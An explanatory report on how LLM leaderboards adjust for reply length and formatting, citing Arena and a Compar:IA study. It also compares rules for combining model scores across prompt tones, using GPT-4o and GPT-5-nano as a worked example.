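Suppose models A and B are equally strong, but A's reply is one unit longer on the rescaled measure. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) describes similar effects as changes in the odds of winning. *RSI Arena* (2026) lists 0.249 as the length coefficient that Arena published in 2024. With that value, A's odds of winning are e^0.249, or 1.28 to 1, which is a 56% chance. A ranking without style control would place A above B. With style control, the length term accounts for A's advantage, and the two models tie.

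When Arena adjusted its ranking for the length and formatting of responses in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length mattered more than formatting. The style-controlled ranking has been the site's default since May 2025.

Zilinskas and colleagues applied the method to about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site, covering 116 models. Bold text and varied vocabulary predicted wins most consistently. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference between two replies was associated with 11% higher odds of winning for bold text and 17% for vocabulary. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 models by at least ten places in the ranking, and the open model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places.

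Zilinskas and colleagues compared the adjusted ranking with other tests and found no sign that it measured ability better than the unadjusted one, so they recommend publishing both. A longer reply may win because it is more complete, and in that case the adjustment discounts part of what makes it good.

Whether to adjust for style in a tone experiment depends on the question. If friendly prompts lead a model to write fuller replies that people find more useful, a company choosing a model for friendly customers should count that benefit. A researcher who wants to know whether friendliness affects anything besides length should adjust for length. Fitting the models' strengths separately for formal and friendly prompts, with and without the style terms, would answer both questions. If two models switch places between formal and friendly prompts in the raw ranking but not in the adjusted one,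 the style of their replies probably explains the switch. The rankings described here do not separate votes by the tone of the user's message.

### Which score to report

Researchers who test each model with several prompts have to decide how to combine the scores. The table applies five rules to the May 2026 results for GPT-4o and GPT-5-nano across all seven tones.

| Rule | Question it answers | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano |
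|---|---|---|---|
| One standard prompt (neutral) | Which model does better with this exact prompt? | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Average over prompts | Which does better across this mix of tones? | 80.8 | 78.7 |
| Best prompt for each model | Which does better after its prompt has been tuned? | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Worst prompt for each model | Which has the higher minimum score? | 79.3 | 71.2 |
| Combined score | Which has a high best score and stays close to it? | 80.9 | 79.4 |

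GPT-5-nano wins under two rules and GPT-4o under three, with no change in the data.

Testing models with one standard prompt takes little work and makes it easy to compare results from different years, but a model can look better just because the prompt happens to suit it. A standard prompt is a reasonable choice for a company that will always use that prompt.

An average across tones suits a product whose users write in many different ways. It should weight each tone by how often users adopt it, since some tones, such as threats, are rare. If every message were either neutral or rude, GPT-5-nano would have the higher average as long as fewer than about 48% were rude.

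Mizrahi and colleagues recommend comparing models by their scores with their best prompts when developers are building one application and control its instructions. They advise checking the chosen prompt on new examples. Each model should also get the same amount of tuning. However, the best-prompt score can be a poor guide to ordinary use. On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B reached 74% with its best instruction but averaged 17% across all the instructions tested.

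A model's worst score matters where a single bad response could do serious harm, such as medical advice to an angry or frightened patient. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which Llama 2 70B scored 9.4% with its worst prompt, 45 points below its best. But the worst score can fall and never rise as researchers try more prompts, so comparing models by their worst scores is fair only if they all receive the same prompts.

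The combined score, also from Mizrahi and colleagues, is the best score multiplied by 1 minus the gap between the best and average scores. They suggest it for choosing one model to use in many applications, where both peak performance and consistency matter. For GPT-5-nano, the gap is 3.7 points, so the combined score is 82.4 × (1 − 0.037) = 79.4.

Publishing every model's score in every tone lets readers compare the models by whichever rule suits them. An uncertainty interval for the difference in score between each pair of models would also show which changes in rank could be due to chance.
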